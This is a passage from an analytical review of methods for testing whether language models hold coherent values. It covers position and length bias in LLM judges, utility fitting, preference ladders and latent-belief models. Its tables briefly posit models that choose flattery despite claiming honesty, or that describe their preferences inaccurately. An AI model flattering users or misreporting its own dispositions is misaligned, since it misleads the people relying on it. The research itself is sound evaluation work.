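| | Self-descriptions | Predicts that it will tell unwelcome truths, and does | Predicts this, but picks flattery |
| **Favors longer answers** because they tell the reader more | Choices | Picks the longer answer when the extra text adds information | Picks it just as often when the extra text is padding |
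| | Inferences | Lowers its opinion of an answer after identifying repetition in it | Identifies the repetition but keeps the same opinion |
| | Judgments of others | Faults the writer of a short answer for specific omissions | Faults the writer even when nothing is missing |
| | Explanations | Points to information found only in the longer answer | Praises padding as thorough |
| | Self-descriptions | Says that it favors thorough answers but not padded ones, and chooses accordingly | Says this, but picks padded answers |
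| **Favors the second answer** because later answers tend to be better | Choices | Stops favoring the second answer when told that the order is random | Favors it just as strongly |
| | Inferences | Expects later answers to be better in similar lists | Has no such expectation |
| | Judgments of others | Finds it reasonable for another judge to give weight to order | Calls that judge biased |
| | Explanations | Mentions the order | Cites only content, whichever answer comes second |
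| | Self-descriptions | Says that it favors later answers | Denies any such tendency |

An isolated disposition would produce many of the observations in the last column. A single one isn't enough to rule out the attitude in question, since even Rafael's concern for football lacked one of the expected connections. But a model that fails on most rows probably doesn't have the attitude.

### The order swap

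Take a question with two answers, and call the accurate one A. Ask it many times with A first and many times with A second. Let p1 be the chance that the model chooses A when A comes first, and p2 the chance that it chooses A when A comes second. Then:

content effect = (p1 + p2)/2 − 1/2

position effect = (p1 − p2)/2

The content effect is the distance between the model's average rate of choosing A across the two orders and one half, the rate we would expect if content made no difference. The position effect is how far the rate rises above that average when A comes first, which is also how far it falls below when A comes second. It is positive if the model leans toward the first answer and negative if it leans toward the second. A model that always picks the second answer never chooses A when A comes first (p1 = 0) and always chooses A when A comes second (p2 = 1), so its content effect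 is 0 and its position effect is −0.5.

Suppose one model has p1 = 0.90 and p2 = 0.80. Its content effect is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 and its position effect is 0.10/2 = 0.05, so it chooses mostly by accuracy. A second model with p1 = 0.90 and p2 = 0.15 has a content effect of 0.525 − 0.50 = 0.025 and a position effect of 0.75/2 = 0.375, so it mostly picks whichever answer comes first.

If researchers had always put the accurate answer first, they would have seen 0.90 for both models and might have credited both with the same concern for accuracy. Asking more questions in that order would not have distinguished the models, because the chance of choosing the accurate answer when it comes first is one half plus the sum of the two effects, and that sum is 0.40 for both.

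Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that, in a statistical model of judging, we need to ask in both orders to separate a preference from the effect of position. The log-odds of choosing A over B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. θ is the strength of the preference for A, and β is the strength of the bias toward the first position. Asking in both orders gives two equations, which we can solve for θ and β. If A always came first, we could raise θ by any amount, lower β by the same amount and predict the same choices.

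A position pull that is constant in log-odds has a larger effect on the model's choices when the question is close. Suppose β is 0.5 and ties are impossible. If the two answers are evenly matched (θ = 0), the model chooses A 73 percent of the time when A comes first and 27 percent when it comes second, a position effect of 0.23. If A is clearly better (θ = 1.5), the model chooses it 98 and 88 percent of the time, and the position effect is only 0.05. A small position effect on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that position has little pull on the model.

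When researchers average the results of the swap over many questions, A has to stand for the same thing in every question, such as the accurate answer. Otherwise the content effect can't be interpreted. Averaging can also hide a position preference if the model favors the first answer on some topics and the second on others. And if the first answer is always labeled "A," as it was in Zhang and colleagues' prompts, a preference for the letter will look like a preference for the position. Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels independently of the order.

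Averaging over both answer orders removes the effect of position from the result, but the model still tends to favor an answer because of its position. Swapping the order also doesn't show whether the model's choices are consistent with each other across many questions, and that requires separate tests.

### Position bias in models used as judges

Most of the evidence comes from models that developers use to judge which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues gave three such judges pairs of machine-written summaries of news articles, in both orders, and asked for a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. They then counted "biased samples," the pairs for which the judge chose a different summary when the order was reversed, excluding ties.

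| Judge | Biased samples | Chose the second summary both times | Share of biased samples | Share of all comparisons, assuming 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 83.0% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 794 | 87.4% | 79.4% |

A percentage of biased samples shows which position a judge favors when answer order changes its verdict, but not how often order changes it. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 are similar, at 83 and 87 percent. As a share of all comparisons, however, Claude-Haiku-4.5 followed the second position almost three times as often.

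Zhang and colleagues report only the shares of biased samples and don't state the total for these counts, so the last column is an inference. The total was probably 1,000, because their main experiments used 1,000 pairs and the 800 training pairs alone could not have produced 908 biased samples.

GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary both times on 27 pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 38 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 on one. If we treat the remaining pairs as showing no position effect, the formula above gives position effects of about −0.12, −0.02 and −0.40 respectively. This is slightly rough, because some of those pairs changed in other ways, presumably from a choice to a tie.

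Zhang and colleagues' own estimates of β show a similar pattern. Ignoring ties, they imply that the odds of choosing the second of two evenly matched summaries are about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 to 1 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. The odds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are about 1.2 to 1, and its estimate is compatible with no position bias.

Answer order affects the verdicts of newer models much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 and two from 2024. Besides swapping the answers, they sent each original prompt twice, because a judge may change its verdict by chance even when the order stays the same. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, changed about 15 percent of its verdicts after a swap and about 9 percent after a repetition, so the order accounts for about 6 percent. None of the 2026 models exceeded this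 figure, while the figures for the 2024 models were 37 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 percent for GPT-4o.

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed almost none of the position bias found in Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were tested with different prompts. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and to write a short explanation before the verdict, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for one letter and did not mention order. Either difference could have affected the measured bias. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 models is safer, because Lukassen and colleagues gave them the same prompts.

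Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight met the threshold for position bias, although their prompts also included an instruction to ignore the order. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which did not meet that threshold when it judged by writing text. The difference might come from the further training, the lack of a written explanation or the way the verdict is read from the model, but the experiment does not isolate these causes.

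A poorly designed swap can miss position bias. Zhou and colleagues put the better answer first, then second, and measured what share of a judge's initially correct verdicts became wrong. The figure was 9.6 percent for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 9.1 percent for o4-mini and 45.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. This measure detects only a lean toward the first answer, because moving the better answer to second place makes a judge that leans toward the second more likely to be correct. A judge with Claude-Haiku-4.5's lean toward the second answer would have looked almost free of position bias.

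### Length stays with the answer

Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove an effect of length, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The content effect therefore includes the effect of anything that moves with an answer, including its length, tone and formatting. A model with a content effect of 0.35 might be responding to accuracy, or it might be responding to length if the accurate answers were also longer.

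Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could treat length like position, as a feature whose sign flips when the answers are swapped. They have not tested this, and it is hard to see how it would capture a plain preference for length, which favors the same answer in both orders.

It is better to vary length separately and apply the same arithmetic. Suppose that, averaged over both orders, a model chooses the accurate answer 90 percent of the time when it is the longer one and 60 percent when it is the shorter one. The accuracy effect is then 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and the length effect is 0.30/2 = 0.15. This model favors accuracy, but length also has a substantial influence.

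Zhou and colleagues did something similar by making the better answer shorter and the worse one longer. They used another model to discard pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. Of the verdicts each model had initially got right, Claude-3.7-Sonnet then got 11.2 percent wrong, o4-mini 30.5 percent and Qwen3-8B 41.2 percent. Sensitivity to length clearly doesn't always match sensitivity to position, since o4-mini was much more sensitive to length than Claude-3.7-Sonnet but about equally sensitive to position.

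These percentages probably overstate the effect, because they include changes that would have happened by chance. Across all twelve of Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude-3.7-Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

Lukassen and colleagues tested more directly whether models favor length itself, using answers padded with phrases that added no information. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but the 2026 language models penalized them. When the better answer was the padded one, the 2026 models changed between 13 and 20 percent of their verdicts, compared with at most about 3 percent on a plain repetition.

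This is strong evidence against the idea that these newer models favor length as such. It also fits the table's prediction for a model that cares about informing the reader, though a simple aversion to wordiness would explain it equally well. It is less clear whether the changed verdicts were mistakes. The original answers in this test were meant to be equally correct and complete and to differ only in clarity and coherence. Padding may have made the better answer less clear, in which case switching to the other one could be a fair judgment.

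### Whether position bias is always isolated

Position bias is the obvious candidate for an isolated disposition, but a large position effect doesn't prove that the bias is isolated. The model might use position only to break near-ties, or it might hold a view about what the order means.

Someone who has to take one of two identical apples may take the left one out of habit, without valuing its position. A model could likewise pick the second of two answers out of habit in a forced choice, a question in which it must pick one of the options and can't say that they are equally good. This habit would be connected to the model's judgments in one way, since it would operate only when the model judged the answers to be about equal. But the model would still have no reason to pick the second answer over the first.

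Some typed decision models behave almost exactly this way. When Tev1, D1 and Solar Decide gave both options a probability of one half, they always returned the option shown first. These ties occurred in 414, 251 and 117 of 15,195 requests respectively. But Lukassen and colleagues excluded the ties from their verdict counts, so the ties cannot explain the position bias found in the same models.

A tie-breaking habit is harder to detect when the tie is only approximate. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes mostly altered verdicts of which the typed models were unsure. When most of their tests are pooled, 30 percent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3 percent of those given with a probability above 0.9. Tie-breaking would produce this pattern, but so would a constant pull toward one position, as the log-odds example shows. To tell these apart,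 we need to know whether position still moves the probabilities when the model has a clear favorite. There is some sign that it does, since in the position test and three others, the median typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts.

Researchers can also let the model declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal how often a judge rates the options as equal. For example, a judge that picks A 60 percent of the time might never rate them equal, or it might favor A 30 percent of the time, favor B 20 percent, and rate them equal the other 50 percent, splitting those forced picks 60 to 40 in favor of A. If an option's position only breaks ties, most of the position effect should disappear once the judge has a tie option and uses it.

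By this test, tie-breaking poorly explains Claude-Haiku-4.5's choices. The model could have called a tie, but on about 79 percent of pairs, assuming there were 1,000 pairs in total, it picked whichever summary was shown second in both orders. Human raters scored the two summaries equally in only about 15 percent of their judgments. They often disagreed about which summary was better, so more pairs than that may have been close, but probably not enough to account for the 79 percent.

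A model with a view about order might treat the second answer as a correction of the first. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this by placing the better answer first and inserting "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two. The order stayed the same, but the second answer now looked like the result of further thought. After this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 33.7 percent of its initially correct verdicts wrong, compared with 11.9 percent for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 7.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. Some models may therefore be sensitive to what the order seems to mean. But the effect could also come from association, since corrections often follow the word "wait" in ordinary text.

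A more direct test is to tell the model how the answers were ordered. Researchers could say nothing in one condition, say in another that a coin toss decided the order, and say in a third that an editor put the best answer first. If the model favors the second answer because it believes that later answers are better, hearing about the coin toss should remove the effect, and hearing about the editor should reverse it. If the effect stays the same in all three conditions, and the model can correctly repeat what it was told, the disposition is isolated from a belief that ought to affect it. A fourth condition could state an irrelevant fact, such as how someone chose the font, to check whether any added sentence has the same result.

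Telling a model that a coin toss decided the order of the answers is different from instructing it to ignore the order, because the model must infer for itself that the order shouldn't affect its choice. The typed models' failure to follow Lukassen and colleagues' instruction therefore suggests isolation but doesn't establish it. Asking a model why it chose the second answer may not help much either, because it can cite the answer's content and leave out the effect of position.

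Even a model that passed the coin-toss test would be using the order only as evidence about which answer is better. If it valued anything, it would value good answers rather than second place.

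## Testing whether a model's choices fit together

Swapping the order of two answers shows whether a model's choice between them depends on their content. If the model values something, its choices across many questions should also fit together, so that some help us predict the rest. Researchers have looked for this fit by trying to place a model's choices on a single scale of utility, and by trying to trace its answers to a single degree of belief.

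### From forced choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B." They measured how often the model chose one event over the other, usually by repeating each question ten times and using both orders.

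They then fitted a utility model, which assigns numbers to the events so as to reproduce these rates as closely as possible. Each event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted rate of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap in utility into a probability. If every variance is one half, the denominator is 1. A gap of 0 then gives 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives 84 percent.

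We can use the scale to predict the model's choices between untested pairs. Suppose the model chooses x over y 84 percent of the time and y over z 69 percent. With the same variances, x is 1 above y on the scale and y is 0.5 above z. So x is 1.5 above z, and the model should choose x over z about 93 percent of the time. If it usually chooses z instead, a single scale describes its choices badly.

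Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. If a coin toss settled each preference, a quarter of triples would be cycles. Utilities fitted to the models' choices also predicted choices left out of the fit, and were more accurate for larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, relabeled the options or put long programming logs in front of them.

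In addition to forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues gave models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers could also predict utilities from the models' internal states. They concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, including some that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4o chose as if one life in Japan were worth roughly ten in the United States, though it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

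They also noticed that a model sometimes gave the same letter in both orders, and interpreted this as expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit for a wide range of models. But averaging would also cancel a consistent bias toward one position, so the better fit doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

### Why a good fit is not enough

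Suppose a model always picks the longer of two descriptions. Its choices will never form a cycle, because if x is longer than y and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z. We could predict every choice by using word counts as utilities, including choices between pairs we had held back. The model would pass the test for coherent preferences without caring about any of the events described.

If a model's choices fit together well, that only shows that something orders the options consistently. The ordering could depend on something trivial, such as an option's length, though length is very unlikely to explain why a model prefers less poverty to a kayak. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) looks for features that help predict which of two names or numbers a model will pick. A model could have consistent preferences among numbers without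 valuing any of them.

A position bias fares differently, because averaging over the two orders gives every event the same utility.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a related objection, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. We can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, but choices that come from values should also extend sensibly to new cases. Mazeika and colleagues did predict choices between new pairs of events, but the utility model had already ranked the events in those pairs. Their test didn't show how the choices would change if one of the events became better or worse.

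A consistent ranking doesn't show whether the sizes of a model's preferences are consistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how much a given person would pay for various things. If she would pay $900 for a laptop and $400 for a tablet, she should be willing to pay $500 to exchange the tablet for the laptop. The models' estimates departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. These were judgments about other people, though, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences are consistent in this way.

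### Strengthening one feature at a time

Ajayi and colleagues start from the principle that an agent who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Otherwise it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, which is a cycle.

*Incoherent Values?* tests this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set, building a seven-step "ladder" around each one. The original statement is step 4. Steps 1 to 3 weaken whatever makes it desirable, and steps 5 to 7 strengthen that quality. The paper's slides show a ladder built around "A human is happy for ten minutes." At step 1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 she feels happiness more intense than ever before in her life. If the original statement describes something bad, such as a recession, the higher steps make it milder.

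The researchers removed statements that have no single feature to strengthen, such as the abolition of the Electoral College, which either happens or doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 ladders, and human reviewers marked 35 of them for revision. GPT-5.5 then audited all 146 in three ways:

- It compared every pair of steps within a ladder in both orders. The ladder passed if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step at least 95 percent of the time.
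- It judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. The researchers dropped a ladder if there was strong evidence against at least four of its six transitions.
- It ranked all seven steps from a shuffled list. The ladder passed only if the ranking matched the intended order exactly.

One hundred ladders survived all three checks. For the main test, the researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements on other subjects. They ran 20 trials per pair, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose the ladder statement. Each ladder and comparison statement together give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if its win rate never falls from one step to the next:

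p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p3 ≤ p4 ≤ p5 ≤ p6 ≤ p7

Suppose a model chooses the seven happiness statements over some fixed alternative 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20. Its win rate rises at each step, from 0.10 to 0.90, and the curve passes. If the fifth count were 9 instead of 13, the curve would fail, because the win rate would drop from 0.50 for ordinary happiness to 0.45 for strong happiness.

This rule is stricter than the principle behind it. If a model's win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the curve breaks the rule, but the model still prefers both steps to the alternative. There is no cycle, because a cycle requires the win rate to cross one half in the wrong direction.

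The rule is also lenient in allowing flat curves. A model that always picked the second option would choose the ladder statement in 10 of the 20 trials at every step, so all 3,000 of its curves would pass. A high score is therefore evidence of coherent preferences only if the model's choices also change from step to step.

### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the model either answering at once or reasoning first.

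| Model | Reasoning | Chose the higher step within a ladder | Curves that never fell | Curves with a significant rise | Isotonic fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% | 0.880 |
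| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% | 0.914 |

All six versions almost always chose the higher of two steps on the same ladder. But when they compared those steps with something else, the steps' win rates often fell as the steps got higher. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the higher step 99 percent of the time within ladders, but the win rate fell somewhere on 59 percent of its curves.

Turning reasoning on raised the share of curves that never fell by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full model. Size had a less consistent effect, since Mini did better than the full model in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, though three sizes from one family are too few to settle the question.

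Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell from 76.0 to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 71.9 to 74.0 percent for Nemotron-3-Super, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 percent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The average across all 16 configurations was 59.5 percent.

The last two columns of the table measure the overall trend, which shows whether the models responded to the steps at all. A curve has a significant rise if the model chose higher steps more often according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a statistical test. Across all configurations, 77.2 percent of curves did. The isotonic fit measures how closely a curve follows the best line that only rises or only falls. It averaged 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. Most curves that failed the strict rule therefore still had a clear trend.

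For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a regression to 80 percent of the pairs of steps and comparison statements, then used it to predict the model's choices on the other 20 percent. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the regression gives a higher probability of choosing the ladder statement to a trial in which the model chose it than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

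The AUC averaged 0.918. Some of this came from differences between the comparison statements, some of which are much harder to beat than others, so the AUC was still 0.664 with the step labels shuffled. The true labels did significantly better than shuffled ones for 95 percent of ladders.

The trend measures help interpret the highest scores. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the largest share of curves that never fell, but only 58 percent of its curves rose significantly, the smallest share. Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curve is nearly flat. On many pairs, its preference for one subject over the other may have been so strong that the steps made no difference.

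Reasoning also reduced the share of significant rises for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves can't explain all of the benefit, because the isotonic fit improved as well.

### How chance and wording could produce failures

With only twenty trials, chance can change the result. Suppose a model's true win rates matched the passing curve, rising from 0.10 to 0.90, and each trial were an independent random draw. By a binomial calculation, the observed curve would drop at least once about 60 percent of the time. A perfectly coherent model whose preferences strengthened gradually could therefore often fail the test.

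The actual experiment probably had less random variation than this. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so a repeated question should usually get the same answer. They also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, where chance is less likely to reverse two neighboring steps. But ten identical trials provide little more evidence than one. The test for a rising trend treats them as separate pieces of evidence, so it may find too many significant rises.

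Ajayi and colleagues describe a way to check whether the falls in a curve are due to chance. They resample each step's results 2,000 times and count the resampled curves that never fall. If fewer than half never fall, they would treat the observed falls as real. They don't report the results, and the threshold looks too strict, because even the passing curve would score only about 0.40 by the calculation above.

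Wording is more likely to cause failures. Each step changes the text as well as the desirable feature, and the researchers tested only one wording per step. In a real failure from the slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, and the ladder's win rate fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7.

A preference for longer text could have caused the fall from step 3 to step 4, because step 3 describes the mild happiness in some detail, using 22 words, while step 4 is the original seven-word statement. That preference couldn't have caused the other fall, because step 7 is the longest on the ladder. But step 7 also mentions tears and involuntary physical reactions, which may have made it sound less pleasant.

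Researchers could test whether wording causes the falls by writing several versions of each step and averaging over them. If most of the falls disappeared, wording would be the main cause. That sensitivity to wording would still be some evidence against integration, because someone with a firm view about whether a person's happiness matters more than an alligator's life shouldn't change her mind when a sentence gets longer.

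For most of the ladders, the audit did not establish whether each step changed only the intended feature. Only nine of the original 146 clearly passed this check, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers wanted to remove only ladders with strong evidence against them, so they did not exclude any for being inconclusive. At least 91 of the final 100 were therefore inconclusive.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the tested models preferred the higher step in about 97 percent of direct comparisons. Even if a step changed two features at once, a model that prefers it to the previous step should not choose it less often than the previous step against a third option. Steps that barely differ are a bigger problem, because a model might rank them correctly when comparing them directly and still rate them about equally against an alligator's life. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that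 some ladders may contain such steps.

A fall could also occur because the model has no settled preference. Someone may be unable to rank ten minutes of happiness against the life of an alligator, and adding slightly more happiness might not help her decide. If we forced her to choose each time, she might pick arbitrarily and appear to have cyclic preferences. If a model is in the same position, its choices are a poor guide to its values, but its preferences aren't contradictory.

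Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't just be noise, because they cluster in certain subjects. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 percent on life and species but 40 percent on religion and 38 percent on personal freedom. But failures caused by noise would also cluster wherever the options were close in value. The comparisons between subjects are also weak, since the final set has four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

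Each ladder also varies one feature at a time, so the study doesn't show how models trade features off against each other. Six of the 16 configurations are versions of GPT-5.4, which limits how far the findings about size and reasoning generalize.

Even allowing for these doubts, current models respond to how good an outcome is, but small changes often move their choices in the wrong direction. The study does not show how much of this comes from contradictory preferences and how much from wording or from options the model rates almost equally.

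### Predicting answers from a single degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder test coherence differently, by asking whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts the model's other answers about the same case. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. It is a latent variable, meaning that researchers infer it from its effects and never observe it directly.

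Each of the three domains has 500 cases. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and the unknown fact is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about a social science experiment and must judge which of two conditions had the higher average result.

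For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs in separate prompts. Three were probability reports: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely." The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without further instructions. The other 12 used four thresholds, each presented in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as a bet, and as how bad one mistake is compared with the other. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease is above one third. The same threshold can be presented as an instruction to screen if the probability is at least one third, or as a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

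The model behind the analysis is simple. Let z be the degree of belief, between 0 and 1. When asked for a number, the language model reports a probability that varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no decision j, the log-odds of a "yes" are:

log-odds of yes = αj + βj × (log-odds of z)

Here βj is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With a large βj, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as its belief grows, and αj sets the point at which it switches. If βj is 2 and αj is 1.39, a model that assigns disease a 20 percent probability answers "yes" 20 percent of the time. At a probability of one third it answers "yes" half the time, and at 50 percent it does so 80 percent of the time.

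Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They did not use the true facts about the patient, player or experiment to infer z.

For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, a single stated probability was enough for over 90 percent of this predictive performance.

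The researchers also estimated the parameters without one framing or domain, then predicted the decisions in it. These predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when a decision was framed as a bet, even though the terms were equivalent, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Adding a second latent variable, or allowing a more flexible relationship between belief and decision, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

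This is good evidence that a capable model's answers about a case have something in common, but it doesn't prove that the common factor is a belief. If a model responded to every question about kidney disease according to the patient's age, a single number would also predict its answers well. The findings about thresholds make this explanation less plausible, because the strongest model tended to act at roughly the probability the instructions specified, which suggests that the inferred number works as a probability. Smolin and Wilder note that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their test also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

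### What a test for values would need

Researchers could test values similarly by inferring how much a model cares about something from some of its responses, then predicting the others. They can't simply replace "degree of belief" with "degree of concern for honesty," though. A belief about kidney disease varies from patient to patient, but a value should stay roughly constant across cases, even though the amount of honesty at stake changes.

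One way to set up the test is to compare honesty with a rival feature, such as length. Suppose a model has to favor one of two reports, A and B, in several kinds of task. Let H be how much more accurate A is than B, and L how much longer it is. For each task j:

log-odds of favoring A = aj + bj × (hH + lL)

The weights h and l represent how much the model favors accuracy and length, and they must stay the same across tasks. The other two numbers set the starting point and the amount of noise for each task. Since bj scales both weights by the same factor, only the ratio of h to l matters.

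Suppose that when a model picks between two reports, 200 extra words make up for one additional error. If the same preference guides its other responses, 200 words should also make up for one error when it grades the reports or advises an editor which one to print. If 20 words are enough when it grades them, no single pair of weights for length and errors fits both tasks.

For a convincing test, researchers would also have to estimate the model's beliefs first, because H should reflect which report the model believes to be more accurate. They would have to vary other rival features, such as whether the user will welcome the answer, separately from accuracy. And they would need different kinds of responses, such as choices between answers, judgments of a salesman and advice to a shop, because success across many near-identical forced choices would only repeat what the utility scale already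 shows.

There is no standard unit for caring about honesty, so the test has to rely on tradeoffs. Smolin and Wilder could avoid this problem because a probability of one third means the same thing in a medical case and in a game, and it implies which bets are worth taking.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to such a test. It estimates from direct questions how much a model cares about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, then predicts the outcomes of the model's choices in games. It compares predicted and actual outcomes only in the final round of each game, where the model has no later moves to plan for. The predictions for the model's own payoff were wrong most consistently, while the other errors varied by model and game. So preferences that describe a model's answers to questions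 may not predict its choices in games.

### Why both results can be right

Ajayi and colleagues describe current models as substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested, whereas Smolin and Wilder find the most capable models highly coherent. These conclusions are compatible, mainly because the studies set different standards. Ajayi and colleagues count a single drop anywhere on a seven-step curve as a failure. Smolin and Wilder use a latent-variable model, which can make many small errors and still predict most of the variation.

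When Ajayi and colleagues used a looser standard, they too found that choices were largely consistent, with an average AUC of 0.918 on held-back choices. If Smolin and Wilder had used a stricter standard and failed a language model for any answer that didn't fit its inferred belief, even their best models would probably have failed often.

The subject matter also differs. All the questions about a patient concern one fact, and probability provides a common measure for the answers. A model comparing a person's happiness with an alligator's life has no such measure, and people find such comparisons hard too. A model could therefore plausibly have fairly coherent beliefs about kidney disease but unsettled preferences between unrelated goods.

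The studies may also have tested models of different ability. Smolin and Wilder got their strongest results from a group of models that includes GPT-5.6 Terra, which was released after the GPT-5.4 models. We would need to run both tests on the same models to know how much this matters.

### Coherent choices with no effect on effort

Even if a model passed every test of this kind, with no cycles, no falling curves and the same tradeoffs in every forced choice, its preference might still influence only its choices.

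Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an influence on the quality of a model's writing. They first fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the texts without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them.

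Excluding ties, the judges chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

A conscientious translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, because she always does her best. That explanation doesn't fit the models, which were not already doing their best. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try harder, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 percent of the time. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences in the prompt could affect their work.

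The models may not have believed the prizes were real, though the harmful ones still had an effect. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that these preferences motivate the models the way a person's values would. A comparable test for honesty would measure whether a model that reliably picks accurate answers also checks its claims more carefully when a mistake would mislead someone.

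## Testing the links to beliefs, praise, blame and regret

If a single concern for honesty explains a model's choices, it should also affect how the model judges liars, honest people and its own lies. We can test this by asking the model several kinds of question about one situation, then changing the situation a little at a time.

### A matched set for honesty

Suppose a test report says that a vacuum cleaner runs for 20 minutes on a full charge, but most customers want one that runs for 40. We first check that the model can state the figure correctly when we ask for it. We then collect five responses:

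1. The model answers messages for the shop, and a customer asks how long the battery lasts.
2. A salesman who has read the report says 40 minutes, and the model judges what he did.
3. A saleswoman says 20 minutes and loses her commission, and the model judges what she did.
4. The model itself told an earlier customer 40 minutes, and it judges that message.
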